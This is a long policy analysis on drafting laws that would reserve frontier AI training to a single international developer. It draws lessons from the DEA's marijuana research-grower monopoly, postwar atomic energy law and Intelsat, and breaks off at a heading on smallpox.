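The redraft would let the agency lower the top threshold but leave any increase to Congress. The original requires the agency to review its high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and fix any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz objects that the review should also remove thresholds that have become unnecessary. That is a fair complaint about an open licensing scheme, but here, raising the top threshold would return part of the reserved field to private companies. The redraft should expressly grant the agency the power to lower the threshold. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists recent changes in administrative law among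 the obstacles to updating such definitions quickly.

The law should omit the 2024 draft's provision on reissuing rules that Congress has disapproved. Ordinarily, an agency may not reissue such a rule in substantially the same form. The draft treats a rule as different if one material threshold changes by 20%, which is a very small change for a compute threshold. If Congress rejected a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the agency could reissue it at 8 × 10^25, the difference between a 30-day and a 24-day run on the same machines. Mowshowitz would delete the provision even from the original draft, and it would do more harm in a law that shuts whole companies out of a field.

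#### Scoring and scope

Most of the training rubric can stay, but its items would become conditions that the International Developer must meet rather than factors for choosing among applicants. A good score on one item could no longer make up for failure on another. This tier would drop the factor for the applicant's "reputation" because the agency would have no other applicant to compare.

Two other criteria in the original draft fit an international body badly. The first requires applicants for a deployment permit to have a plan to prevent use in places that lack adequate AI safety legislation. Applied literally, this might oblige the developer to withhold its models from some of its own member states, so the redraft would refer to compliance with the treaty instead. The second requires officials to weigh the benefits of open-source release and forbids automatic decisions about it. For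 top-tier models, the redraft would have to ban open-source release automatically, because anyone could run a model once its weights were published, and the monopoly on training would then protect very little.

The permit should also cover only the developer's own work. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC might run a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power that people could use remotely. Without a clause against transferring or sharing the permit, a company could train its own frontier model on those machines.

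Hardware permits could stay open to companies. In Smith's example of separate licences, Microsoft would hold one for the data centre and OpenAI would hold another to develop a model inside it. The International Developer could likewise rent a licensed data centre, although a body as worried about theft as MAGIC would probably want to own its machines.

#### Refused companies

For the top tier, the redraft would drop the original's appeal board for companies, because the quality of a company's safety plan would no longer affect the result. The Administrator would decide whether the applicant is the International Developer and give written reasons. A refused company could then ask a court whether that decision was correct. It could also argue that the exclusive rule is unconstitutional, and drafters should expect that challenge immediately.

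The full appeal system would remain for every other permit. The International Developer could use it too, unless its legal immunities required a different arrangement. The original also gives an official legal standing to challenge an agency head who is not cautious enough. That role would be worth keeping, because under a monopoly nobody else may have much reason to object when the regulator approves a risky run.

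The criminal penalties also need to change. Under the original, a developer who trains after being refused a permit commits a felony and faces 10 to 25 years in prison, while one who uses or improves a frontier model without a permit commits a misdemeanour and faces six months to a year. Mowshowitz dislikes that this gives developers a reason not to apply. A single-licensee law would make that incentive far stronger, because companies would know in advance that they could not qualify. They would not apply, so they would not be refused, and the felony provision would rarely cover them. The redraft would have to make it a felony to knowingly train a top-tier system without a permit, even if the developer never applied for one.

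#### If part of the law falls

The original's severability clause, which governs what happens if a court strikes down part of the Act, would need the most careful rewriting. It keeps the rest of the Act in force unless that would make security risks worse, and it calls for courts to amend an unconstitutional provision where possible. Critics mocked this language, while Mowshowitz thought most of it sensible. But if a court struck down the rule that only the International Developer may apply and left the rest standing, the top tier would become a licensing scheme open to every company. A judge might decline to rewrite the rule. The redraft should therefore provide that if the exclusive rule fails, the Administrator may issue no top-tier permit to anyone until Congress legislates again. A court could strike down that fallback too, but it would at least know what Congress wanted.

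The law could keep the president's emergency powers but add a sentence forbidding their use to authorise another developer. Otherwise, a president could start a national crash programme simply by declaring an emergency.

Much of the rest needs no change, including registration and monthly tests for medium-concern systems, hardware monitoring, whistleblower protection and annual reports to Congress. The conflict-of-interest rules bar people who have worked at a frontier laboratory in the past three years from senior posts, and bar senior officials from lobbying for three years after they leave. These rules should explicitly cover the International Developer, which would be the agency's only top-tier licensee and a tempting future employer for its staff.

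### The shorter proposals

The Blumenthal–Hawley outline, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, would need to add a compute threshold, a statement that the licence covers training, and an eligibility rule like the one above. Several of its existing provisions would also conflict with running a secretive international laboratory. Developers would have to disclose essential information about training data and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate models. The oversight body might share enforcement with state attorneys general, so the developer could also face enforcement by all fifty states. If China, Russia or another target of the outline's export controls joined the consortium, the law would need an exception for transfers to that country. Congress would probably argue more about that exception than about the licence itself.

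In *A Narrow Path*, countries act first and build international institutions afterwards, which is the right sequence for a single-licensee law. The simplest adaptation would reserve a class of training in national licensing law from the start, with no eligible applicant until the plan's second phase creates one. The plan would also need to specify which institution receives the mandate. ControlAI's American brief offers a drafter more to work with, but it has an expert AI Security Board define key thresholds. If that board could raise the threshold for the reserved class, a majority of its members could reopen frontier training to companies. The reservation would therefore have to be written into the statute, where the board could not change it.

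### Starting the law before the licensee exists

If Congress passed the illustrative redraft before any treaty existed, no organisation would meet the definition, so the licensing requirement would act as a moratorium until the treaty was in force. The developer could then apply for a licence without another Act.

Some legislators would prefer the whole law to take effect only when the treaty does. That avoids stopping domestic companies for the sake of an institution that may never exist, but the wait could be very long. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still has not entered into force, because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. A training law tied to a treaty like that might never take effect. Even a short delay would encourage companies to begin their largest training runs before the law applied.

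The law would work better if its provisions took effect at different times. The ban and the duty to report current runs would begin soon after enactment, and the exclusive licence would become available when the treaty entered into force for the country. The developer would still have to apply and satisfy the safety conditions, so it would not matter if the treaty took effect years before the laboratory was ready. Drafters should be wary of requiring the president to certify the developer's readiness, since a president could then block the licence indefinitely by declining to sign.

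A legislature might also delay the ban until a certain number of other countries have passed equivalent laws. This answers the complaint that one country is restraining itself while its rivals continue. But then the ban doesn't take effect until the last country needed has acted, and each government has a reason to let the others go first. It might be better to start the ban at once and provide for a review if the other countries have not acted within, say, two years.

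Legislators must also decide whether the ban should expire. If it lapses after three years unless Congress renews it, the excluded companies could end it by getting one bill blocked, which usually takes only 41 senators. They could also spend the three years buying chips and preparing their next training run. If the ban never lapses, a country could keep a moratorium for decades because treaty negotiations had failed and nobody wanted responsibility for ending it. A third option would keep the ban in force but require a recorded vote in each chamber on a fixed date if no treaty exists by then. Legislators would have to take a position, though a deadlock would leave the ban in place.

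#### Companies already training

The grandfather clause covers training runs that companies have already begun. Exempting all of these runs would reward whoever started the largest one before the law took effect. Under the illustrative redraft, a company that had used 6 × 10^25 FLOP by the law's starting date could continue to 10^26 FLOP and would then have to stop. It would have to report the run within 30 days and could keep the unfinished model under an ordinary weights permit.

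A company that had already passed the threshold would have to stop training on the starting date. The US Constitution forbids punishing conduct that was lawful at the time, so prosecutors could not charge the company for its earlier training, but Congress could still regulate how the company used the model afterwards. The redraft would let companies keep serving existing models to customers under the high-concern rules, but would count further training as new work. Otherwise a company could keep improving an exempt model for years.

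Some companies will ask for compensation, especially those with long contracts for chips and power. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft compensates innocent parties, and a legislature could adapt that provision. The legislature might instead let the International Developer buy the contracts and hire the staff. That would lose less political goodwill than leaving billions of dollars of equipment idle, and it would give the new body a head start. It would also give the largest companies a strong interest in the terms on which governments set up the body.

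#### If the body collapses or the country leaves

If the statute has no provision for the consortium's collapse, the ban would probably stay in place, because the old developer would no longer qualify and neither would anyone else. A drafter could undo this by carelessly copying a clause common in American laws that implement free-trade agreements, which ends the law when the agreement terminates. That clause is reasonable for tariffs, but in a training law it would end the ban on the day the consortium failed, and companies could start racing again.

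Under the illustrative redraft, the ban would stay in force even if the treaty ended. If the consortium dissolved, its permits would end and the regulator would take custody of any weights in the United States until Congress decided whether to destroy them or transfer them to a successor. A successor could apply for a permit if a new treaty gave it the sole mandate. If members only suspended the developer's work, its permit would also be suspended, and the eligibility rule would not change.

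Withdrawal is harder to handle than collapse, because a government may withdraw in order to build its own system. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice, which may be less time than a large training run takes. A domestic ban that lasted two years beyond withdrawal would give other countries more warning and the departing country's legislature time to reconsider. During those two years, the consortium could not train in that country, because it would no longer hold its mandate under a treaty in force there, and domestic companies would still be banned from taking its place. In the United States, Congress could still repeal the ban at any time, because one Congress cannot bind another. But the clause would at least prevent a president from reopening frontier training just by sending a notice of withdrawal.

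## What does Schedule I drug registration show about a ban with licensed exceptions?

American drug law has combined a general ban with licensed exceptions since 1970. It also limits the number of manufacturers and includes a treaty clause, two of the provisions that could make a training licence exclusive. For about five decades, only one grower could lawfully supply marijuana to researchers in the United States, though Congress never passed a law naming that grower.

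### From ban to registration

The Controlled Substances Act makes it a crime to manufacture or distribute a controlled substance "except as authorized" by the Act (21 U.S.C. § 841). Authorisation takes the form of a registration, the Act's name for a licence. Since *Ruan v. United States* (2022), prosecutors of a registered doctor have had to prove that the doctor knew or intended that a prescription was unauthorised. Section 822 requires every manufacturer to register each year. Growing a plant counts as manufacturing, so a botanist who wants marijuana only for her own experiments needs the same kind of registration as a pharmaceutical company. Congress gave the power to register applicants to the Attorney General, who delegated it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

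The Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Section 812 reserves Schedule I, the strictest, for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. It includes heroin, LSD and ecstasy. The Attorney General can add a drug or move it to another schedule without a vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld the power to schedule drugs temporarily in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

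Under 21 U.S.C. 823(a), the DEA "shall register" an applicant to manufacture Schedule I or II drugs if registration is consistent with the public interest and with American obligations under treaties in effect on 1 May 1971. Because of that date, Congress would have to amend the statute for a newer treaty to count. A law licensing AI training would have to name its own treaty.

In *Craker v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, Judge Howard (2013) lists the six factors that make up the public interest. Most concern the applicant, such as past convictions and experience with controlled drugs, but the first concerns the whole market. To prevent diversion, the leakage of drugs from legal to illegal channels, the DEA must consider limiting bulk manufacture to "a number of establishments which can produce an adequate and uninterrupted supply" under "adequately competitive conditions". Schedules III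 to V have no such limit.

If a single-licensee law copied the current drug law's wording on competition, an excluded company could argue that one developer cannot compete with itself. An earlier drug law, from 1960, would be a better model because it did not mention competition and allowed only "the smallest number" of manufacturers that could meet demand.

Production quotas under section 826 limit how much of a drug each registered manufacturer may make in a year. The AI equivalent would be an annual limit on training compute. This limit could apply even to a sole licensee, so that its monopoly did not let it train ever larger models as fast as it could buy chips.

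*Controls To Enhance the Cultivation of Marihuana for Research* (Federal Register, 2020) describes how the DEA handles an application to manufacture a Schedule I drug. The applicant completes a questionnaire, and the DEA publishes a notice. Existing manufacturers of the same class of drug, and others who have applied to make it, then have 60 days to object. Investigators also visit the site. If the DEA wants to refuse, it must give its reasons and offer a hearing before an administrative law judge, but the head of the agency makes the final decision. Scientists who only study a Schedule I drug need a separate registration, and the federal health department assesses their qualifications and the merits of their study plans.

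| Provision (title 21) | Function in drug law | Counterpart in a training law |
|---|---|---|
| Section 841 | Bans unauthorised manufacture and distribution | Ban on unlicensed frontier training |
| Section 812 | Sorts drugs into schedules | Compute thresholds and capability tests |
| Sections 822 and 823(a) | Registration of manufacturers, with public-interest and treaty tests | Training licence, eligibility rule and duty to refuse what the treaty forbids |
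| Section 823(a)(1) | Limits the number of bulk manufacturers | Restriction to one developer |
| Section 823(g), formerly 823(f) | Registration of researchers | Access for outside scientists |
| Section 826 | Production quotas | Annual compute allowance |

### One grower for half a century

The University of Mississippi has grown marijuana for the federal government since 1968, before the Act existed. Its National Center for Natural Products Research holds a DEA registration and a contract with the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), part of the health department. NIDA opens the contract to bids every five years. In May 2021 the centre was still the country's only approved supplier of marijuana for research, according to the DEA (2021).

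Anyone could apply to become a second grower, so on paper this was an open licensing scheme in which the regulator had granted one licence. The government also had some control over the University of Mississippi, because it could award the next contract to another university. No single country would have that kind of control over an international developer.

The DEA defended the monopoly partly by citing the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty that took effect for the United States in 1967. The treaty requires a country that allows cannabis growing to put one government agency in charge, unless its constitution prevents that. The agency must decide where cannabis may grow, license the growers and set how much land each may use. It must also buy the whole crop, take physical possession within four months of the harvest, and control wholesale trade, imports and exports. The DEA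 argued that an independent second grower would break this monopoly.

However, the treaty does not require a single grower. Its monopoly covers trade in the harvested crop. The Justice Department's *Licensing Marijuana Cultivation in Compliance with the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2018) explains that the drafters imposed the monopoly because they believed private traders had diverted large quantities of drugs. Under the same rules, India licenses farmers to grow opium poppies and requires them to hand their entire harvest to the government.

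### Lyle Craker's application

Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to become the second grower. The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), a non-profit that hoped to turn marijuana into an approved medicine, would pay the costs. The DEA had not decided three years later, and Craker sued over the delay. In November 2004 an appeals court ordered the agency to respond, according to *In the Matter of Lyle Craker, A Timeline* by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that sided with Craker. The DEA proposed to refuse his application the next month.

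An administrative law judge heard nine days of evidence in 2005 and recommended in February 2007 that the DEA approve the application. The judge saw little risk of diversion and did not think the treaty was an obstacle. The judge also found the existing supply inadequate, because NIDA had refused marijuana to some researchers who already had DEA registrations and the health department's approval, and concluded that bidding for one contract every five years was not adequate competition.

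In January 2009 the DEA's deputy administrator rejected the recommendation on three grounds: the treaty, the adequacy of supply and competition, and the role of MAPS's president, Rick Doblin, who had admitted that he regularly smoked marijuana. She later softened the third ground but kept the other two, and denied Craker's motion for reconsideration in August 2011.

The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Craker in April 2013. It held that the refusal could stand on the public-interest test alone, so it never decided whether the treaty required a monopoly. NIDA held more than 1,000 kilograms of marijuana, over ninety times what Craker proposed to supply. It supplied researchers at cost or for free, and Craker could bid for the contract himself. The court found nothing improper in treating these conditions as adequately competitive.

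Craker's best argument was that the DEA should compare supply with all the research that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, not just the projects that NIDA accepted. The court disagreed and added that he had not shown a shortage even by his own measure. But NIDA controlled the stock and rejected some of the people who wanted it, so a large surplus was weak evidence that researchers could get what they needed. An international developer could create the same problem if it lent computing power to outside scientists, approved only a few of their projects and reported a surplus.

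The case suggests that a regulator can defend an unwritten monopoly in court better than a drafter might expect, but it is weaker support for that conclusion today than it was in 2013. The court found the clause on supply and competition ambiguous and accepted the DEA's reading because it was reasonable, even though the agency had taken a different position in earlier cases. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A judge would now have to decide independently what the clause means, and might well prefer Craker's interpretation.

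### The secret opinion and the new rule

In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would register more growers. They could operate independently if they obtained the agency's written approval before distributing any marijuana. By March 2020 the agency had 37 pending applications (DEA, 2020) and had not decided any of those submitted under the new policy.

The applicants did not know that the Justice Department had reviewed the policy and found it unlawful. In June 2018 Henry Whitaker, a senior lawyer there, concluded that the existing Mississippi arrangement violated the Single Convention in three ways. Two agencies shared duties that belonged to one, neither agency took physical possession of the crop, and the university rather than the government stored and shipped it. The 2016 policy had similar faults. Whitaker wanted the DEA to buy and take possession of the whole crop of "each licensee",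 which implies that the DEA may license several growers.

Reason's *A Formerly Secret Memo Explains the DEA's Long Delay* describes the opinion as a break with nearly half a century of policy under both parties. The Justice Department published the opinion in April 2020, only after the Scottsdale Research Institute, an Arizona company that had applied to grow marijuana, sued to see it. Until then, applicants could not dispute the interpretation that was holding up their applications.

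Foreign practice was mixed. The State Department's lawyers said that Australia, Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom also let private growers distribute marijuana without the government buying it. Whitaker replied that a handful of countries could not change the treaty's text, and he pointed to the Czech Republic, whose growers must sell to a state institute. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the treaty, had not objected to the American scheme, but Whitaker did not take its silence as approval, and its views do not bind the parties.

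This shows a weakness in a duty to refuse whatever a treaty forbids. The treaty's text had barely changed, but its effect on American applicants depended on a government lawyer's opinion. Under a training law, a future administration could use the same power to loosen the restriction by concluding that the treaty allowed a second developer. Drafters could reduce that risk by giving the treaty's own institutions the authority to interpret it or, more simply, by writing the exclusive rule into the statute as well.

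The DEA issued its new rule in December 2020. Under the rule, the agency would buy every crop, though it expected to leave most of the marijuana in secure storage at the grower's site. Because the government must buy the whole crop, a scientist who grew marijuana for her own study would have to sell the harvest to the DEA and then buy back the amount her quota allowed.

In May 2021 the DEA sent draft agreements to three applicants. Barclay Damon's *DEA Awards Additional Applicants Opportunity to Research Marijuana at the Federal Level* names them as Biopharmaceutical Research Company in California, Groff North America in Pennsylvania, and Scottsdale. The agency approved Scottsdale's registration that autumn. In *Craker v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, Judge Kayatta (2022) reports that Craker's new application was still pending in August 2022, 21 years after he first applied.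 The court upheld the new rule and found that it set no fixed cap on the number of growers.

The DEA moved from one grower to several without direct involvement from Congress, which supports the earlier worry that a regulator could end an unwritten monopoly by granting a second licence. But the DEA took five years to license more growers after announcing that it wanted to, so an unwritten monopoly can also outlast the policy behind it.

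### What the monopoly cost researchers

While Mississippi was still the only supplier, the DEA's count of researchers registered to study marijuana rose 149%, from 237 in November 2014 to 589 in June 2020. By then, almost three quarters of all Schedule I researchers were registered for marijuana or its extracts and derivatives. Having a single supplier did not stop people from entering the field. But these figures measure permission, and a registered researcher could still be unable to get the right plants.

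Many complaints were about the plants. Three years after Craker's defeat, MAPS's *Memorandum in Support of Registration to Manufacture Marijuana* argued that Mississippi had failed to meet the demand from FDA-approved research, causing long delays, and that researchers had no other source when NIDA lacked a strain they needed. NORML's *DEA Announces Intent to License Marijuana Growing Applicants* (2021) complained that the university had no strains high in cannabidiol, a compound with medical uses. The Scientist's *DEA Moves Toward Approving More Research Marijuana Growers* reports that when the DEA approached Scottsdale in 2021, its president, Sue Sisley, told *Science* that she could finally use "real-world cannabis" in her studies.

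These critics all had an interest in ending the monopoly. MAPS and Sisley wanted new growers, and NORML campaigns for legal marijuana. The evidence from Craker's hearing was also less damning. The administrative law judge found the marijuana good enough for research, and the DEA reported that researchers were satisfied overall. Still, the DEA itself said in 2020 that it wanted more growers to diversify the supply, which matters because even a tonne of marijuana is of little use to a scientist who needs a different variety.

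There is less evidence on waiting times, and Craker's case is too unusual to represent the others. Some commenters on the 2020 rule asked for decisions within 30 days, 90 days or six months. The DEA replied in the Federal Register that the 60-day period for objections made 30 days impossible and that it had limited resources for vetting applicants. It declined to set a single deadline for all growers, though the statute already set time limits for deciding applications from manufacturers supplying clinical trials.

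Congress later set more deadlines. Under the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act of 2022, the DEA generally has 60 days to approve a complete application for marijuana research or ask for more information. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, permanently placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I. It also created a faster route for research on any Schedule I drug if certain federal departments conduct or fund the study, or if the FDA allows it to proceed as a trial of a new drug. Under this route, a scientist already registered for Schedule I or II research can begin 30 days after notifying the DEA. If the scientist isn't registered, the DEA has 45 days to register the applicant or start proceedings to refuse.

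The 2025 Act also lets registered researchers make small quantities of a drug for a study without a separate manufacturing registration, though this does not cover growing marijuana. If a drug enters Schedule I while a registered researcher is studying it, the researcher can usually continue by applying within 90 days. Congress made permitted research easier while extending the ban. A training law could also make research easier by setting deadlines for outside scientists who want to study the international developer's models. Exceptions for small quantities would be riskier, because developers can build a frontier model in stages.

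### Moving marijuana to another schedule

Mississippi's monopoly ended because the DEA registered more growers under Schedule I. The government is now moving some marijuana out of that schedule. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to move marijuana to Schedule III. The following April, the Justice Department (2026) announced the first step, which applies to FDA-approved products containing marijuana and products covered by a state medical marijuana licence.

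The rest remains in Schedule I. The DEA finished a hearing on it in July, but its chief administrative law judge paused the case in late September after opponents of the change asked him to consider a new report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The auditors found that the DEA lacked comprehensive procedures for scheduling drugs, although its final decisions had agreed with the health department's advice in all 84 cases they reviewed (Mondaq, *"Marijuana" Rescheduling Delayed, Again. What It Could Mean, And What Comes Next*, 2026). The judge refused to reopen the hearing but allowed more briefs (Angell, *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*, 2026). By 6 November, the parties had filed their final briefs, but the judge had not yet made his recommendation.

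Opponents are also challenging the April order in court, and the two sides have proposed a timetable running to February 2027. Meanwhile, The Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026) reports that the DEA is accepting registrations from medical marijuana manufacturers, distributors and testing laboratories. Five years earlier, the country had only one lawful grower of marijuana for research.

The Justice Department (2024) concluded that the Single Convention does not require marijuana to be in Schedule I or II. It reasoned that the DEA could place the drug in Schedule III and add restrictions by regulation to close a "modest gap" between that schedule and the treaty. This is compatible with Whitaker's opinion, since both assume that the United States must apply the treaty's controls. The 2024 opinion gives the DEA more choice about where in American law to put them.

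A single-licensee law risks letting officials end the monopoly without amending the clause that creates it. The limit on the number of drug manufacturers applies only in Schedules I and II, so it no longer covers a drug once the DEA moves it to Schedule III. A rule that stops the regulator from raising the compute threshold would block the most obvious equivalent for AI. But officials could also exempt a very large model by classifying it as a narrow system. The statute should define the narrow-system exemption itself and give the regulator no power to widen it.

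### How far the comparison holds

Drug makers can work in small batches and hide a laboratory in a house, and marijuana growers need little more than a field or some lamps. Frontier training needs so many chips that inspectors could visit everyone able to obtain enough of them. The size of the illegal drug market is therefore poor evidence that a training ban would fail within a country. Training abroad raises separate problems, as do drug offences committed abroad.

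A banned drug is easier to define than frontier AI training. A chemist can test a sample and tell a court what it is, and heroin has the same molecular structure now as in 1970. Fentanyl is the closest drug parallel to frontier training, because chemists could alter the molecule slightly and produce a substance that was not on the list. Congress responded by banning a whole class of related structures, but even that class has a fixed chemical description. A compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, even if nobody tries to evade it.

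Diversion would be worse with AI. Stolen marijuana gets used up, but a thief can copy stolen model weights without limit. The DEA's argument that each extra manufacturer adds risk is therefore stronger for frontier developers than for marijuana growers. Its related worry about oversupply matters much less, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

For the same reason, a training treaty could not simply copy the Single Convention's design, in which many licensed growers sell to one government buyer. The exclusive right has to cover training itself. If companies trained frontier models and handed the weights to a public body, nobody could be sure that they had not kept a copy, and handing over a system that had become dangerous during training would come too late.

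The University of Mississippi also grew marijuana for other people to study, whereas an international developer would mostly use its own models. Outside scientists could not turn to another supplier, even in principle. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I provisionally while it waited for the results of studies, and the drug stayed there for more than fifty years. For most of that time, researchers depended on one grower. Under a training monopoly, legislators would need evidence that others could train safely before deciding when to relax the law, and almost all of it would come from the developer, which would lose its monopoly if they did. A legislature that planned to review the ban on a fixed date would need to require the developer, well before then, to give outside scientists the access and test results they would need to advise legislators.

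## When has the law reserved an activity to one body before?

The marijuana monopoly grew out of a research contract, without a vote in Congress, but governments have created monopolies in other fields deliberately. In 1946 the United States reserved the production of material for atomic bombs to its own government, while proposing that an international authority take over this work worldwide. In the 1960s the United States and its allies founded an organisation to run a single global satellite system. Since the early 1980s, governments have confined the smallpox virus to two laboratories.

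### The plan for an atomic authority

In March 1946 a panel of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer completed a plan for the State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (reproduced by Atomic Archive). It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority do all the dangerous nuclear work itself, including mining and enriching uranium, running reactors that make plutonium, and researching explosives. Countries and companies could do everything else under licence from the authority, including medical research with radioactive tracers and some power generation.

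The consultants considered giving the authority a monopoly on all nuclear work but decided against it. They wrote that such a monopoly would be "hard to live under", and that the whole scheme might lose its support if people resented the restrictions. They also wanted scientists outside the authority to keep working in the field, so that its own experts did not become an isolated bureaucracy. Both are reasons to reserve only the top tier of AI training.

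The consultants' boundary between safe and dangerous work relied heavily on "denaturing", a treatment meant to make fuel useless for bombs but still usable in reactors. They acknowledged that new methods might undermine it and said the authority should keep re-examining the boundary. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out that denaturing of this kind is not technically possible. The plan would therefore have left some dangerous reactors in national hands. An exemption for narrow AI systems carries a similar risk.

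Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a modified plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the division between dangerous and licensed work but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Atomic Archive's text of his speech, he called for swift punishment of anyone who ran a dangerous project without the authority's licence, with no country able to veto that punishment in the UN Security Council. National atomic agencies would be subordinate to the authority as far as its work required.

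Baruch's best argument for a monopoly was that it would make violations easier to detect. If only the authority could run dangerous plants, anyone else running one would be an "unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for. An exclusive training licence would have a similar advantage, because any other developer's run above the threshold would be illegal whatever its purpose. But inspectors would still have to distinguish training from other heavy uses of the same chips, whereas a uranium enrichment plant has few innocent uses.

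Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an outright ban instead. States would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, to destroy existing ones within three months, and to punish violations under their own laws. Baruch had already argued that nobody would trust a ban without effective enforcement.

Each proposal favored the country that made it. The Soviet proposal would have disarmed the United States almost immediately. The Baruch Plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through without losing much. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which other governments understood as a veto.

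By then, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. The authority was never created, so it provides no evidence of how well an international monopoly would have worked.

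### The American monopoly on fissile material

Seven weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States created a monopoly of its own. Section 4 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* barred anyone from producing fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium used in bombs) or owning a plant for producing it, except as the section allowed. It made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the exclusive owner of such plants. The Act exempted research facilities too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. That exemption resembles a compute threshold, though it depends on how fast a facility works as well as how much it produces.

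Section 5 gave the Commission ownership of all fissile material in the country, with compensation for previous owners. Researchers could borrow it in quantities too small for a weapon. Section 11 revoked patents on inventions useful only for producing fissile material or for atomic weapons, again with compensation. Revoking these patents removed part of the financial incentive to do the forbidden work. Anyone who passed on nuclear secrets with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

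The Commission had to own the plants, but it could hire contractors to run them. The contractors had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract the work without permission. General Electric, for example, took over running the plutonium plant at Hanford in 1946. An international developer could use companies in the same way. Their engineers would help with its training runs, but the companies would not hold training licences.

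Congress wanted competition in other uses of atomic energy. Section 7 required the Commission to issue licences on a "nonexclusive basis" and to refuse or restrict any licence that would encourage a monopoly. Before licensing a new kind of use, the Commission had to report to Congress and wait 90 days. In practice the Commission could license little, because a reactor that produced plutonium as a by-product still fell under the government monopoly.

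Section 8 is the most useful provision for anyone drafting a training law. If the United States later joined an international arrangement, any conflicting part of the Act would stop applying while the arrangement was in force. Congress prepared to hand over the monopoly before any international body existed to receive it. The president could not arrange the handover alone, because the section covered only treaties approved by the Senate and agreements approved by Congress.

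Section 8 would have returned the nuclear monopoly to the American government if the treaty ended, whereas the illustrative AI redraft would leave nobody able to train frontier AI. Copying section 8 would guarantee that somebody could continue the work, but it would also reward a government for leaving the treaty.

After the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, extreme secrecy seemed less useful than winning allies, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts*. The Republicans who led the congressional committee on atomic energy had also always favoured private development. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors and use fissile material under licence, but the Commission kept title to the material until Congress changed the law in 1964, according to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. The government monopoly therefore lasted eight years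 for reactors and eighteen for the material. Congress opened the activity that industry wanted while keeping the ban on private manufacture of atomic weapons, which people feared. The owner of a trained AI model, however, can often use it for both commercial and dangerous purposes.

### Satellites and Intelsat

The US government created the satellite monopoly partly to prevent one by AT&T. The company carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, and in 1960 it told the federal regulator that it planned to build its own satellite system. The government feared that AT&T would neglect poorer countries, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. The Communications Satellite Act, which President Kennedy signed in August 1962, provided for a new private company, Comsat, to develop a global system with other countries. The president appointed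 three of its fifteen directors.

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat to own a global communications satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Comsat, the only American participant, managed Intelsat and at first held about 60% of the votes. But 14 kinds of important decision needed some support from other members. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40% and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself.

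The legal monopoly had exceptions from the start. Section 102(d) of the 1962 Act allowed additional systems if the national interest required them. Under Article XIV(d) of the permanent agreement, a member that planned a separate international system had to consult Intelsat to avoid "significant economic harm" to the global one, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. The agreement also exempted systems built solely for national security. This exemption did little damage to a commercial telephone network, but in an AI treaty, an exemption for military training could become the main way countries race to develop AI.

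For years these exceptions mattered little, because few could afford a rival system. A newcomer would also have had trouble finding customers, since in most countries the telephone monopoly owned a share of Intelsat and decided whose satellite signals to accept. The Soviet Union started its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small.

American companies then asked for permission to compete. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate international systems were required in the national interest, and in 1985 the Federal Communications Commission began to approve applicants with conditions. Approved applicants could not connect to the public telephone network, a restriction that protected Intelsat's main business, and each needed a foreign partner willing to complete the consultation with Intelsat. PanAmSat, one of these companies, launched its first satellite in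 1988.

The 1962 Act had always contained the exception, so Reagan did not need Congress to change the law. A similar clause in a training law would let a single president license a national competitor, and so would unrestricted emergency powers.

In the ORBIT Act of March 2000, Congress set an April 2001 deadline for Intelsat to become a private company and threatened to restrict its access to the American market if it did not privatise in a way that favoured competition. Intelsat became private in July 2001. Forethought also attributes the change to competition in rich countries and to the end of the Cold War, which made influence over poorer countries less valuable to Washington. Even so, the ORBIT Act is a warning that a member with a large enough market may be able to change an international developer without leaving it or persuading the other members to amend its treaty.

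### Smallpox in two laboratories

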